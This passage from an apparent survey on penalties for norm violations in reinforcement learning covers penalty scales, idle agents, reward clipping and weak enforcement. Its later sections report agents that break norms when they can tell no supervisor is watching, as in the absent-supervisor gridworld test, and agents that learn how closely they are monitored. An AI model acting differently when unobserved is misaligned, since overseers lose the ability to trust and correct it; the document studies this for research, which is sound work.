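The published rewards seem to contain an error. In Precipice Plunge, where the player earns points by climbing down into a cave, the reward at the smallest penalty is given as 610. Yet an agent trained without penalties earned only 243, as did a human player. The numbers make sense if the experimenters recovered the task reward by adding back the full violation score instead of the scaled one they had subtracted. Correcting for this gives 242 at both of the smaller penalties. The table shows the corrected rewards, followed by violation scores.

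| Penalty scale | Precipice Plunge | Collateral Damage | Remedy Rush |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 242 / 408 | 72 / 41 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.5 | 242 / 399 | 70 / 33 | 46 / 23 |
| 1 | 197 / 2.3 | 65 / 25 | 18 / 6.0 |
| 2 | 205 / 1.2 | 39 / 8.6 | 0 / 0 |

In Precipice Plunge, violations are measured by the health lost in falls. The player can leap straight to the bottom or follow a winding path down, and the agents switched from leaping to taking the path somewhere between a penalty of 0.5 and a penalty of 1. This switch is the closest match to the courier, whose choice also changes all at once when the penalty crosses a threshold.

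In Collateral Damage, the player fires rockets at enemies while bystanders walk nearby. The player has no single safe alternative to switch to. As the penalty rose, the agents became more careful but hit fewer enemies.

Remedy Rush is the worst case. The player should collect healing items and avoid harmful ones, but the agent trained with the largest penalty collected almost nothing, even though a better result was possible. An agent trained with an automatically adjusted penalty earned 38.2 points with a violation score of 4.9. Even at a penalty scale of 2, that leaves 28.4 points after penalties, compared with roughly zero for the agent that collected almost nothing. This is probably because an untrained agent picks up harmful items about as readily as useful ones, so with a large penalty it learns to stop collecting before it has learnt to tell them apart.

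The exact numbers are less reliable than these patterns. Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents at a scale of 1 for their main experiments, and in Remedy Rush those agents earned 28 points instead of 18.

A penalty could cause some of these effects by changing how the agent learns, and others by changing how it chooses between actions. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly separates the two by applying the penalty only after training. The model's parameters stay fixed, and a multiplier makes it less likely to choose actions that it predicts will cause an immediate violation. Across multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000, larger ones still lowered the return and usually lowered the violation rate.

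In the same experiments, each agent had a limit on how much harm it could do per episode. For a simulated four-legged robot, whether violations fell depended on how they were measured. An automatically adjusted multiplier reduced the share of episodes over the limit from 21% to 18%, but the average excess across all episodes rose from 1.56 to 2.23 because the robot exceeded the limit by more when it did so. Violations can't vary in size under the Pac-Man ban, where each ghost eaten counts as one violation.

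A sweep also shows the penalty's effect only for the algorithm used in it. Spoor and colleagues repeated part of their work with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old experience, and in their preliminary results the trade-off between return and violations differed from PPO's. A designer who changes the algorithm may therefore have to repeat the sweep, even if the task and the norms stay the same.

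## When does a penalty distort the rest of the agent's behaviour?

In several experiments above, agents trained with large penalties avoided violations partly by doing less of their task. Sometimes doing less is the optimal policy under the penalty, and better training would only make the agent learn this sooner. In other cases a better policy exists, but the penalty stops the agent from finding it.

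### How much penalty a risky job can bear

In the original example, no penalty could make the courier idle, because its legal route never led to a violation. Now suppose that roadworks sometimes force the van through a closed street, so that the courier breaks the norm on a fraction ε of its legal trips. The shortcut still breaks the norm every time, and staying at the depot earns nothing and breaks nothing. The expected totals are

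Shortcut: 10 − p
Legal route: 6 − εp
Depot: 0

The legal route beats the shortcut when p is greater than 4/(1 − ε) and beats the depot when p is less than 6/ε, so the workable penalties lie between these two limits.

| Chance of a violation on the legal route (ε) | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | none |
| 0.01 | 4.04 | 600 |
| 0.1 | 4.44 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 12 |
| 0.6 or more | no workable penalty | |

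When the risk is small, increasing it barely changes the lower limit, but the upper limit is inversely proportional to the risk. Raising the risk from 1% to 10% cuts the upper limit from 600 to 60. At ε = 0.6, both limits equal 10 and the range disappears. At ε = 0.7, the courier takes the shortcut when p is below 10 and stays at the depot when p is above 10, so no penalty makes it take the legal route. In general, a workable penalty exists only if ε is smaller than the legal route's earnings divided by the shortcut's, which is 6/10 here.

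This differs from the earlier calculation for random environments, which compared every policy with the one that violates least. Here the policy that violates least is staying at the depot. At a 1% risk, a designer who wanted as few violations as possible would set p above 600, and the agent would make no deliveries. The workable range is for a designer who wants deliveries and accepts some violations to get them.

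### The car that never leaves the garage

An agent that strictly ranks its objectives has no upper limit on penalties to stay below. Neufeld and colleagues argue against strict rankings for this reason, using their example of a parked self-driving car. Leaving the garage always brings some chance of a collision, so if the chance inside the garage is zero and avoiding collisions ranks first, the car stays parked, however small the risk or important the trip. The agent also ignores every lower-ranked norm, so a courier that ranked avoiding collisions first would leave urgent medicine at the depot even if it had a duty to deliver it.

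When a penalty is subtracted from the reward, the probability of a violation affects what the agent does. If the chance of a violation on the legal route were one in a million, a penalty of 1,000 would lower the courier's expected score by a thousandth of a point per trip. The courier would go on delivering, whereas one with strictly ranked objectives would stop. To address this, Neufeld and colleagues loosen the ranking by using a small value of b in their metric. A tolerance margin like the one in the Pinocchio thesis would also let the car out, provided the margin is larger than the expected penalty for the trip.

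### When staying at home is the right choice

An idle agent isn't always a sign of a bad penalty. As Knox and colleagues point out, people sometimes refuse to drive because the weather makes a collision too likely. They propose a test that separates sensible caution from excessive caution. Take a drive that succeeds, a drive that crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and find the crash probability c at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

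value of staying parked = (1 − c) × value of success + c × value of crashing

Under a given reward function, driving has a higher expected return than staying parked if the risk is below c, and a lower one if the risk is above c. The designer can compare c with the risk that people accept.

For the courier, the same calculation gives a tolerated risk of 6/p, so a penalty of 600 means accepting violations on 1% of trips. If the people affected would accept violations on only one trip in 10,000, the penalty should be 60,000, and a courier whose legal route has a 1% risk should stay at the depot. Staying there is a distortion only when the route's real risk is lower than the risk the people affected would accept.

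Knox and colleagues applied this test to nine published reward functions for driving and converted the results into kilometres per collision. None required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for such a driver would be acceptable. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world standards don't apply. These crash penalties were much too small, judged by the risks people accept on the road.

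The test also depends on what the agent loses by doing nothing. The courier scores zero for staying at the depot only because nobody assigned another score, and if the parcel contains medicine, leaving it there does harm. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) describes a simulated boat whose designers added a constant loss on every step, because otherwise it could have stayed still somewhere safe and scored zero. They set the loss so that a boat following its path perfectly at a tenth of its top speed, with no obstacles nearby, would score zero overall. If λ is the weight on following the path, the loss is 1.2λ points per step, compared with 2,000(1 − λ) points for a collision.

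Such a loss can widen the workable range, but it also makes hurrying more attractive. Suppose the courier loses 1 point per hour, and the shortcut takes one hour, the legal route two hours and a day at the depot eight hours. With ε at 0.5, the totals become 9 − p, 4 − 0.5p and −8. The workable range for p goes from 8 to 12 without the loss to 10 to 24 with it. The lower limit rises because the legal route takes longer than the shortcut.

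### Penalties for innocent acts

An agent can also be penalised when it has done nothing wrong. Say a faulty camera reports a violation on 5% of the courier's innocent trips, in addition to the real violations on 1% of its legal trips. The courier is then penalised on 5.95% of legal trips, and the workable range of penalties shrinks from 4.04–600 to about 4.25–101. A penalty of 200, which worked well with an accurate camera, now keeps the courier at the depot. This time its idleness is clearly a distortion, since the danger to other people hasn't changed.

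A milder distortion begins at much smaller penalties. Leaving aside real violations, the first route is worth 6 − 0.05p. If a second legal route earns 5 points and has no camera, any penalty above 20 makes the courier switch to it. The courier still delivers and complies, but it gives up a point per delivery to avoid the camera.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) guard against some mistakes of this kind in *NormGym*. In their simulated world, several agents share a grid, and one can push another onto a different square. An agent is penalised for a collision only if it chose to move into the occupied square, and being pushed never counts as breaking a norm. Without this exemption, an agent that did nothing wrong could still reduce its penalties by keeping away from other agents.

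Designers also penalise harmless acts on purpose, because these acts tend to accompany bad driving. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of 19 publications on driving used rewards or penalties for ways of driving, such as changing lanes, instead of only for the results. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In one racing study, the cars failed to find the best line through the track because they received reward for staying in the centre.

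Penalties for side effects carry a similar risk. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) bases such a penalty on reachability, a measure of how easily the agent can still bring about a given state. A state the agent can reach in N steps has a reachability of γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor used only for this purpose. With γ at 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73. If the agent breaks a vase, the reachability of states in which the vase is intact drops to zero.

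The designer has to multiply this kind of measure by a coefficient before subtracting it from the task reward. A coefficient that is too large can cause the same problem as an excessive penalty, because almost any useful action changes something. If the legal route had a side-effect score of 0.2, the shortcut a score of 1 and the depot a score of 0, the formulas from the courier example would give a workable range of 5 to 30 for the coefficient. Knox and colleagues also caution that penalising an agent's impact on its environment may share the problems of penalising particular ways of driving.

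### Accidents that end exploration

Even a penalty well inside the workable range can make an agent idle if the agent is penalised while it is still learning. In the courier example with a 1% risk on the legal route and no false alarms, setting p to 100 makes the legal route worth 6 − 1 = 5 points on average, so the optimal policy is to keep delivering.

Now let the courier learn by Q-learning, moving its estimate a tenth of the way towards each result. After many trips without an accident, its estimate for the legal route is close to 6. Then it has an accident and receives 6 − 100, or −94. The estimate falls to

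6 + 0.1 × (−94 − 6) = −4

The depot's estimate is still zero, so the courier stays there. If it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it never drives again and never learns that the accident was rare. Any penalty above 60 has the same effect, although the workable range extends to 600. The probability of an accident in the first hundred trips is 63%, and one is practically certain eventually.

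Random exploration allows the courier to recover, but more slowly at larger penalties. After the accident, it needs five good trips to bring the estimate above zero if p is 100, and 21 if p is 500. If exploration sends it down the legal route on one delivery in 20, that takes about 100 deliveries in the first case and 420 in the second. With p at 500, there is also a 19% chance of another accident before it has recovered. A smaller learning rate would reduce the effect of each accident on the estimate, but would also slow down all other learning.

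Several experiments with robots and simulated pedestrians fit this account. *OptLayer* (2017) reports preliminary tests on a simulated robot arm that had to avoid an obstacle. The arm never learnt to avoid collisions when the penalty was 20. A penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), the standard training method did not converge when the weight on violations was above 1. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022) found the best results for simulated pedestrians at a collision penalty of about 0.05. Larger penalties made the pedestrians worse at reaching their destinations. Smaller penalties did too, even though a collision already slows a pedestrian down.

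In other tests, large penalties slowed learning or did no visible harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 5 in a grid with a pool of lava, and agents took longer to settle on a policy when the penalty was large. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) compared five penalty weights in another grid. Weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while a weight of 0.001 was hardly better than no penalty. So a tenfold increase can be harmless if the task is easy enough to learn under any of the weights.

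Knox and colleagues describe how a large crash penalty can stop an agent from learning to drive. Early in training, the agent drives badly, and the algorithm correctly learns that driving *this badly* is worse than not moving. The agent then stops getting the practice it needs to improve. In the courier example, this means that ε depends on skill. For a beginner that breaks the norm on half of its legal trips, the workable penalties range from 8 to 12. Once it has cut this rate to 1%, they range from 4.04 to 600. A penalty of 100 is therefore fine for the skilled courier but far too large for the beginner.

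Two remedies are to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well and to raise the penalty as the agent improves. The courier might train with a penalty of 10 while its risk is 50%, 50 once the risk drops to 10%, and 500 at 1%. Knox and colleagues recommend fixing the final penalty in advance, based on the risk that people would accept, and treating the smaller ones as temporary aids. Otherwise the designer might stop at whatever penalty the agent learns well with, which may help explain why the published crash penalties were so small.

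### When one penalty dominates the updates

Neural networks add another problem, because an update that corrects one estimate can spoil the others.

A network might learn from batches of 32 experiences, with each error contributing to the update in proportion to its size. If 31 of the errors are about 1 point and a penalty makes the other about 4,000, the penalty accounts for more than 99% of the combined error. A learning rate suited to errors of 1 point then makes the penalty's contribution thousands of times too large. A lower learning rate prevents this, but the network then learns very little from the other 31 experiences.

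van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, demonstrated this trade-off without any reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to read numbers between 0 and 1,023 in binary form. Every thousandth example was the number 65,535. Ordinary training worked best with a small learning rate, because larger ones led to harmful updates whenever the big number came up. As a result, the network barely improved on the ordinary numbers in between.

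They also showed that updates to the network's earlier layers grow faster than the targets. If every target doubles, the network's errors double, and so do the weights in its last layer once it has adjusted to the new scale. The updates to earlier layers depend on the product of the errors and these weights, so they become four times as large.

Their solution, Pop-Art, keeps a running estimate of the average and spread of the targets and rescales them to a standard size. Whenever the scale changes, Pop-Art adjusts the network's last layer so that its predictions stay exactly the same. This let the network in the number test use a learning rate ten times as high. Rescaling changes how the network learns but not which policy is optimal, so it doesn't widen the workable range.

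Common safeguards limit the size of an update more crudely. Some training programs use the Huber loss, under which all errors beyond a certain size have the same effect on the update. Others scale down the whole update if it exceeds a limit. This prevents a sudden large change to the network, but if one huge penalty pushes the update over the limit, the contribution of every other experience in the batch shrinks too.

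Much of the evidence on scale comes from comparing different video games, so it applies to penalties only indirectly. van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games, whose scores range from single points to thousands. With the original scores, the typical size of an update differed between games by a factor of more than a million. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent on all 57 games together. The agent's median score was close to 0% of human performance without rescaling and 101% with Pop-Art rescaling. A single game with one very large penalty is less extreme, but the network has the same difficulty learning small and large values together.

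### What clipping does to the size of a penalty

The original DQN avoided such problems by clipping rewards, replacing every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1. This makes updates more uniform but also removes differences in size that a designer may have chosen carefully.

For the courier, clipping changes both ends of the workable range. In the simplest version, without accidents, suppose the designer subtracts the penalty p before clipping. The legal route earns 6, which is clipped to 1. With a penalty of 5, the shortcut earns 5, which is also clipped to 1, so the two routes tie even though the penalty is above the compliance threshold of 4. The shortcut scores less than the legal route only when p is above 9. Once p reaches 11, the shortcut's clipped reward is −1, and increasing p further has no effect.

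Clipping also removes the upper limit on the penalty. With a 1% risk on the legal route and a penalty of a million, the clipped rewards are 1 on 99% of trips and −1 on the rest, an average of 0.98, so the courier keeps delivering. If the designer chose a million to reflect how much risk people would accept, clipping discards that information.

Penalties that vary with the seriousness of the violation are affected most. The merchant loses 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for refusing to hand over its goods. Both penalties would become 1, at least when no other reward arrives on the same step. The agent would then try to minimise the number of violations, regardless of how serious each one is.

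van Hasselt and colleagues observed the equivalent effect with positive rewards in the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. Eating a ghost can be worth as much as 1,600 points, far more than a food pellet, but clipping makes both worth 1. The agent trained with clipping was no keener on ghosts than on pellets. When they replaced clipping with Pop-Art, the agent learnt to hunt ghosts and scored more.

Restoring the real reward sizes did not help in every game. In Time Pilot, the agent trained with Pop-Art rushed to destroy a valuable mothership and move to the next level, while the agent trained on clipped rewards shot at anything that moved and scored more in the long run. Across the 57 games, the median difference between the two methods was only 0.4 percentage points. So clipping is often reasonable for playing games, but it is a poor choice when the designer uses the sizes of the penalties to express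 their intentions.

### Learning to wait without learning the rule

*NormGym* shows that an agent may learn little about a norm from being penalised for breaking it. In the experiment, a newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, where six to ten agents move around a grid. It has to reach a particular spot, such as the counter, and then leave. A hidden norm applies to everybody, such as a ban on leaving by the bottom door or on moving two turns in a row. Li and colleagues wrote 50 such norms and made them arbitrary so that an agent couldn't rely on what it already knew.

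The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation. Li and colleagues chose 20 so that the newcomer would never gain from a violation. This penalty cancels the reward for both goals and exceeds the 10 points in step penalties that an agent could avoid by finishing a 100-step episode immediately.

Each norm had its own DQN agent, trained for a million steps in the café. Every agent was trained once with a plain network and once with a convolutional network, which is better suited to reading maps. The training was then repeated without the penalties for violations and collisions. In the tests, the goals were placed so that the shortest path would break the norm. Task success gives half credit for reaching one goal, while joint success requires both goals and no violations.

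| Rewards during training | Task success (plain / convolutional) | Joint success (plain / convolutional) |
|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 100% / 98.3% | 6.7% / 8.7% |
| Penalties | 10.7% / 16.0% | 8.0% / 12.7% |
| Penalties and a reward for progress | 39.0% / 54.7% | 8.7% / 7.3% |

With the penalties added, the agents lost most of their task success and gained almost no compliant successes. Each percentage comes from 150 test episodes, so compliant successes rose by two for the plain network and six for the convolutional one. With only one training run per norm and network, such small gains could be due to chance.

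The agents trained with penalties waited on about 55% of steps and did nothing but wait in roughly a fifth of episodes. Near the end of training, they lost 25.4 and 20.8 points on average, more than the 20 points an agent would lose by doing nothing for a whole 200-step training episode.

Waiting was not the optimal policy. Ignoring discounting, an agent that reaches both goals in 30 steps scores 17 points with no violations, −3 with one and −23 with two, while an agent that waits for 100 steps scores −10. Waiting is therefore worse than reaching the goals with one violation but better than reaching them with two. An agent that has not worked out the rule may do best to stand still, although it would do much better if it knew the rule.

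This probably explains why the results depended on the type of norm. When the norm only restricted which squares or doors an agent could use, joint success was 33.3% for the plain network and 44.4% for the convolutional one. An agent can break such a norm as little as once per trip, and the penalty is always tied to the same place. When the norm restricted how or when an agent could move, both networks had zero task success. An agent that ignores a ban on moving every third turn breaks it about ten times on a 30-step walk and loses 200 points. Early in training, when moves were mostly random, almost any attempt to go anywhere would have brought heavy penalties.

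Li and colleagues didn't clip the rewards, so clipping can't be the cause. They used the Huber loss and limited the size of updates, which makes it less likely that individual penalties overwhelmed the network. But they removed the norm and collision penalties together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. It also tested only one size of penalty, and a smaller one might have let the agents explore more.

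The reward for progress in the last row of the table was meant to get the agents moving. They gained 6 points for each step closer to the goal and lost 6 for each step away from it. Task success rose, but joint success did not consistently improve. Ten steps towards a goal now earned 60 points, enough to offset three violations, so the agents had a reason to move again without having learnt the rule.

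GPT-5.6 Sol, a large language model, achieved a joint success of 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm, but only 44.0% when it had to infer the norm from what it saw. This suggests that the main difficulty is finding out what the norm forbids, although a large language model is a very different kind of agent from a small DQN.

Making a collision penalty larger doesn't necessarily teach an agent how much room to leave around obstacles. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes agents that had to reach a goal without hitting pillars. To get them to keep a safe distance, the experimenters tried raising the collision penalty to 25 and 50 times its original size. Neither increase had the same effect as a reward that varied with the distance to the pillars. A collision penalty is zero for both a near miss and a wide berth, so it gives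 the agent little guidance on how far away to stay. The experimenters don't rule out that an even larger penalty would work, but they note that it might overwhelm the reward for reaching the goal.

*RLVP* reports that agents trained on penalties alone collapsed completely, and it recommends giving agents more guidance about what to do. It advises penalising specific forbidden actions and never a lack of progress, since an agent can most easily avoid unproductive steps by taking none. Each penalty should come with a reward for the compliant alternative, such as checking a customer's identity before changing the account. Training should also include a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, so that the agent doesn't have to discover it by accident. In the tests, agents trained with penalties but without these additions did not reliably both complete their tasks and comply.

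## Does a larger penalty make up for weak enforcement?

In nearly all of the experiments so far, including *NormGym*, the agent lost points every time it broke a norm. Outside a simulation, many violations go unnoticed. A designer can respond by improving detection or by raising the penalty, which is usually easier. The two can have the same effect on an optimal policy, but they often don't on an agent that is still learning. If the agent can tell when nobody is watching, no penalty is large enough to deter it from breaking norms at those times.

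### Becker's argument

The idea that severe penalties can replace frequent checks comes from the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time. On this view, criminals have the same basic motivation as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The assumption is debatable for people, but it almost exactly describes an agent that maximises expected reward.

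Let q be the detection probability, the chance that somebody notices a violation and penalises it. The courier's expected totals are then

Shortcut: 10 − qp
Legal route: 6

and the legal route is better when qp is greater than 4. With perfect detection, the compliance threshold is 4, as before. If a camera catches only one shortcut in ten, the threshold is 40, and if it catches one in a hundred, the threshold is 400. The same division by q works in any task where all violations are equally likely to be detected.

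Catching more violations can take far more resources than increasing the penalty. Catching offenders requires police, courts and equipment, and Becker cites an estimate of about $2,000 per arrest for seven major felonies in the United States in 1965. In reinforcement learning, a designer can subtract 40 points as easily as 4, but finding violations may require a person to watch recordings of the agent. Taken to its limit, this argument implies that enforcers should check almost nothing and set enormous penalties.

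Missed violations do not by themselves make larger penalties more likely to distort the agent's behaviour. When the legal route carried a 1% risk of an accidental violation, the workable range of penalties was 4.04 to 600. A camera that misses nine in ten shortcuts also misses nine in ten accidental violations, so both ends of the range rise tenfold, to 40.4 and 6,000.

With false alarms, a larger penalty can make up for missed violations only if the camera is clearly more likely to report a guilty courier than an innocent one. If the same camera wrongly reports 5% of innocent trips, the courier is penalized on 10% of its trips by the shortcut and 5.05% of its trips by the legal route, and only penalties between about 81 and 119 work. If the camera catches 8% of violations instead of 10% at that false-alarm rate, no penalty works.

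### Learning from rare penalties

A penalty of 5 on every shortcut has the same expected value as a penalty of 50 on one shortcut in ten. Either way, the shortcut is worth 5 points on average and the legal route 6. But the courier has to learn these averages from experience, which takes far longer when the penalty is rare.

| Detection probability | Penalty | Average number of shortcuts up to the first penalty | Standard deviation of the reward | Shortcuts needed for a reliable estimate |
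|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 15 | 900 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 100 | 50 | 9,900 |

"Reliable" here means that the average reward has a standard error of at most half a point, which is half the difference between the two routes.

The size of the penalty makes no difference until the courier is first penalized, because until then its experience is the same as if the norm did not exist. With q at 0.1, there is a 12% chance that the first 20 shortcuts all go unnoticed. Each unnoticed shortcut earns 10 points, and with the same learning rate as before, nine of them raise the courier's estimate of the shortcut's value from zero to 6.1, more than the legal route is worth.

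The estimate keeps rising and falling after that. If it is 5 when the courier next receives the penalty of 50, it drops to 0.5. There is a 39% chance that the next nine shortcuts all go unnoticed, which would bring the estimate back above 6.

A penalty well above the threshold makes the difference between the routes easier to detect. If p is 100 and q is 0.1, the shortcut has an average value of zero, and the agent can get a comparably reliable estimate from about 100 shortcuts. But the larger penalty makes each accident on the legal route more damaging to an agent that is still learning.

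Weak enforcement is often also slow. If someone reviews the camera footage ten steps after the violation, a discount factor of 0.9 raises the threshold at q = 0.1 from 40 to about 115. The courier also has to learn which of its last ten actions led to the penalty.

### Agents that can tell when somebody is watching

These calculations assume the courier doesn't know which trips the camera will catch. If it did, the detection probability would be 1 on some trips and 0 on the rest. On the unwatched trips, the shortcut would be worth 10 however large the penalty, so the optimal policy would take it.

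The absent supervisor test in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) is a small example of this problem. An agent can reach its goal by a short path across a marked tile or a longer path around it. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. The agent loses 30 points for crossing the tile if the supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. The designers want the agent to take the long path every time, but the reward gives it no reason to do so when the supervisor is away.

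*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reuses this test. In an unwatched episode, the agent receives a reward of 47 for taking the short path, although the true value is 17 once the penalty of 30 is subtracted. Raising the penalty to 3,000 would not change the reward the agent receives, because the penalty is not applied in unwatched episodes.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests random inspection as one remedy. If the agent could not tell which half of the episodes the supervisor would check, a penalty of 30 would have an expected value of 15 in every episode, and Becker's reasoning would apply again.

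Another remedy is to avoid training the agent on unwatched behaviour. In *Parenting* (2019), an agent learns from human input and receives no signal for actions that nobody sees. The experimenters trained it with the supervisor present, using 50 queries to the human, and then removed the supervisor. The agent followed the optimal policy in 96 of 100 trials and ran into a wall in the other four. It had never experienced an unpunished shortcut, so it had not learnt to associate one with the supervisor's absence. The method depends on the agent treating watched and unwatched situations alike, which is easier to achieve on a small grid than in a complicated environment.

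### Learning how closely a norm is monitored

An agent that can't see the camera can still learn how often it gets caught. Li, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning of Normative Monitoring Intensities*, studied this with a simulated driver on a five-by-five grid. The driver loses 4 points for each ordinary square it enters, earns 100 for reaching its destination and can stop to park once on the way. Parking legally earns 20 points. Parking illegally earns 50 if nobody notices and costs 100 if somebody does. The two parking spots are equally far from the start and from the destination, so the driver should be indifferent between them when

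50(1 − q) − 100q = 20

which gives a detection probability of 0.2.

Li and colleagues trained agents at detection probabilities from 0 to 1, with ten runs of a million trips at each setting. They compared Q-learning with SARSA, a similar method that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. The SARSA agents switched from illegal to legal parking at a detection probability of about 0.22, close to the calculated value.

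The Q-learning agents gave the legal and illegal parking spots nearly equal values whenever the detection probability was below about 0.15. Rare penalties cannot fully explain this, because the values were nearly equal even at a detection probability of zero, when illegal parking always earned 30 points more. Li and colleagues did not find the cause.

The experiment varied only the detection probability and kept the sanction at 100. By the same arithmetic, the sanction would have to exceed 250 at a detection probability of 0.1, and 550 at 0.05. The experiment doesn't show whether agents would learn to comply under those conditions.

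In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained agents without any enforcement and then made detection certain. The SARSA agents had been earning about 110 points per trip by parking illegally. Their rewards fell sharply for a few trips before they switched to the legal spot and earned about 80. The Q-learning agents also adapted quickly.

Agents would probably take longer to notice that enforcement had stopped, since a compliant driver rarely tries the illegal spot. Li and colleagues note that an enforcer that keeps its monitoring level secret could use this delay to save effort. A large penalty makes this easier. Suppose the courier has learnt under perfect detection that the shortcut is worth 10 − p, and then the camera breaks. If p is 12, the estimate starts at −2 and takes 11 unpunished shortcuts to rise above the legal route's 6. If p is 100, it starts at −90 and takes 31. If the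 courier explores the shortcut on one delivery in 20, it keeps preferring the legal route for about 220 deliveries when p is 12 and 620 when p is 100.

People can respond to a penalty they have only read about. In *Would I lie to you?*, Cardak, Neelim and colleagues (2017) paired 160 participants as advisers and clients. The adviser knew whether conditions were good or bad and could profit by misleading the client. The table shows how many advisers lied when conditions were bad.

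| Penalty for lying | Chance of paying it | Advisers who lied |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 29% |
| 50 | 50% | 24% |

The penalty of 5 and the unlikely penalty of 50 have the same expected value, but only the larger one had a statistically significant effect. Making the larger penalty five times as likely brought no significant further reduction. According to Becker, people with judicial experience held the opposite view, that the probability of conviction matters more than the severity of the punishment.

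The result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because Cardak and colleagues gave participants the penalties and probabilities in written instructions and gave them no feedback between rounds. A Q-learning agent has no instructions and responds only to penalties it has already received.

### A regulator that learns

So far, the enforcer has been a fixed part of the environment. In *Exploring the effects of punishment severity and norm update frequency* (COINE workshop, 2025), Cheang, José and Sichman simulated a regulator that learns alongside the agents it regulates.

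Five players take turns drawing on a shared resource, and each can take up to 1,500 units per turn. The resource regrows by at most 3,750 units per round, so it soon runs out if everybody takes the maximum. A regulator sets a consumption limit and a multiplier that determines the size of the penalty for exceeding it. The regulator's reward is the players' combined reward.

In one experiment, Cheang and colleagues fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3 and ran each version ten times. Groups with multipliers of 2 and 3 tended to consume more in total because they did not exhaust the resource as quickly. Letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable gain.

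Cheang and colleagues suggest that a heavier fine gives the players a stronger learning signal, but multipliers of 2 and 3 may have worked better simply because they made exceeding the limit unprofitable. If a multiplier of 1 means losing one point for every unit above the limit, and each unit is worth one point, then a player profits from exceeding the limit at 0.5, breaks even at 1 and loses at 2 and 3. Cheang and colleagues do not know whether the pattern continues beyond 3.

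In the other experiment, they let the regulator revise the norm every 50, 100, 200 or 500 turns, in episodes of up to 1,000 turns. With revisions every 50 turns, consumption reached about 600,000 units per episode, compared with roughly 750,000 if the resource had always regrown at its maximum rate. Consumption later fell by about a third, which they attribute to unstable training. Groups with a 200-turn interval did not settle at the level of those with more frequent revisions, and groups with a 500-turn interval never reached it.

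A regulator that acts every 500 turns makes only two decisions per episode, so it gets little practice and may react too late to save the resource. A larger fine would not obviously help, since it would only make the players stick more closely to a limit that may be wrong. But Cheang and colleagues did not vary the fine and the interval together, and their players could not break the limit unnoticed. The experiments do not show whether harsh fines can make up for infrequent revisions or missed violations.

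### Penalties that depend on the offender's record

Without a regulator, agents have to punish each other. *Efficient Norm Emergence through Experiential Dynamic Punishment* (Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) simulates 1,000 agents in a network where a few hubs have very many neighbours and many outliers have few. An agent that breaks the norm gains 3 points, and every other agent loses 1. Only the violator's neighbours can see the violation and punish it.

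An agent loses 2 points when it punishes another, so it has a reason to leave punishment to others. To counter this, agents can also punish a neighbour that ignores a violation.

Instead of a fixed penalty, Mahmoud and colleagues used one that depends on the offender's recent record:

penalty = unit × share of recorded actions that were violations × number of violations

An agent with one violation in ten recorded actions receives a penalty of 0.1 units. The penalty is 1 unit for ten violations in 100 actions and 10 units for ten violations in ten actions. Each punisher keeps only recent actions in memory, so the penalty falls once an offender starts to comply.

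With a fixed penalty of 9, agents almost stopped breaking the norm, but their average probability of punishing a violation was only 0.4 to 0.7. With a record-based penalty and a unit of 9, that probability was 0.7 to 0.9. A record-based penalty with a unit of 1 also established the norm, though it took slightly longer, while a fixed penalty of 1 did not establish it at all. The fixed penalty of 1 probably failed partly because an agent saved 2 points by ignoring a violation but risked losing only 1 point to each neighbour that noticed.

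In one respect, a larger penalty made up for weak enforcement. An outlier has fewer neighbours to punish it than a hub does. With a unit of 9, the penalty one neighbour imposed on a persistent offender peaked at about 54 for an outlier and 23 for a hub, then fell after a few punishments because the offenders changed their behaviour. With a unit of 1, the peak was only 12.

Agents that were reluctant to punish needed much larger penalties, because a hub incurs the loss from punishing many times. The largest of these penalties was 180, with a unit of 9.

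A record-based penalty works less well if violations go unnoticed. Mahmoud and colleagues assume that neighbours record every violation. If neighbours instead noticed only one violation in ten and mistook the rest for compliance, an agent that broke the norm ten times in ten would appear to have broken it once. Its penalty would be 0.1 units instead of 10, so a tenfold drop in detection would reduce the penalty by a factor of 100.

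### Learning to punish the right agent

Agents also have to learn how to punish, and until they do, even a severe penalty may have little effect. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained groups of agents to forage for 24 kinds of berry. Each berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after eating it, an agent started to get only 1 point per berry. Groups without any rule never learnt to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came too long after they ate it.

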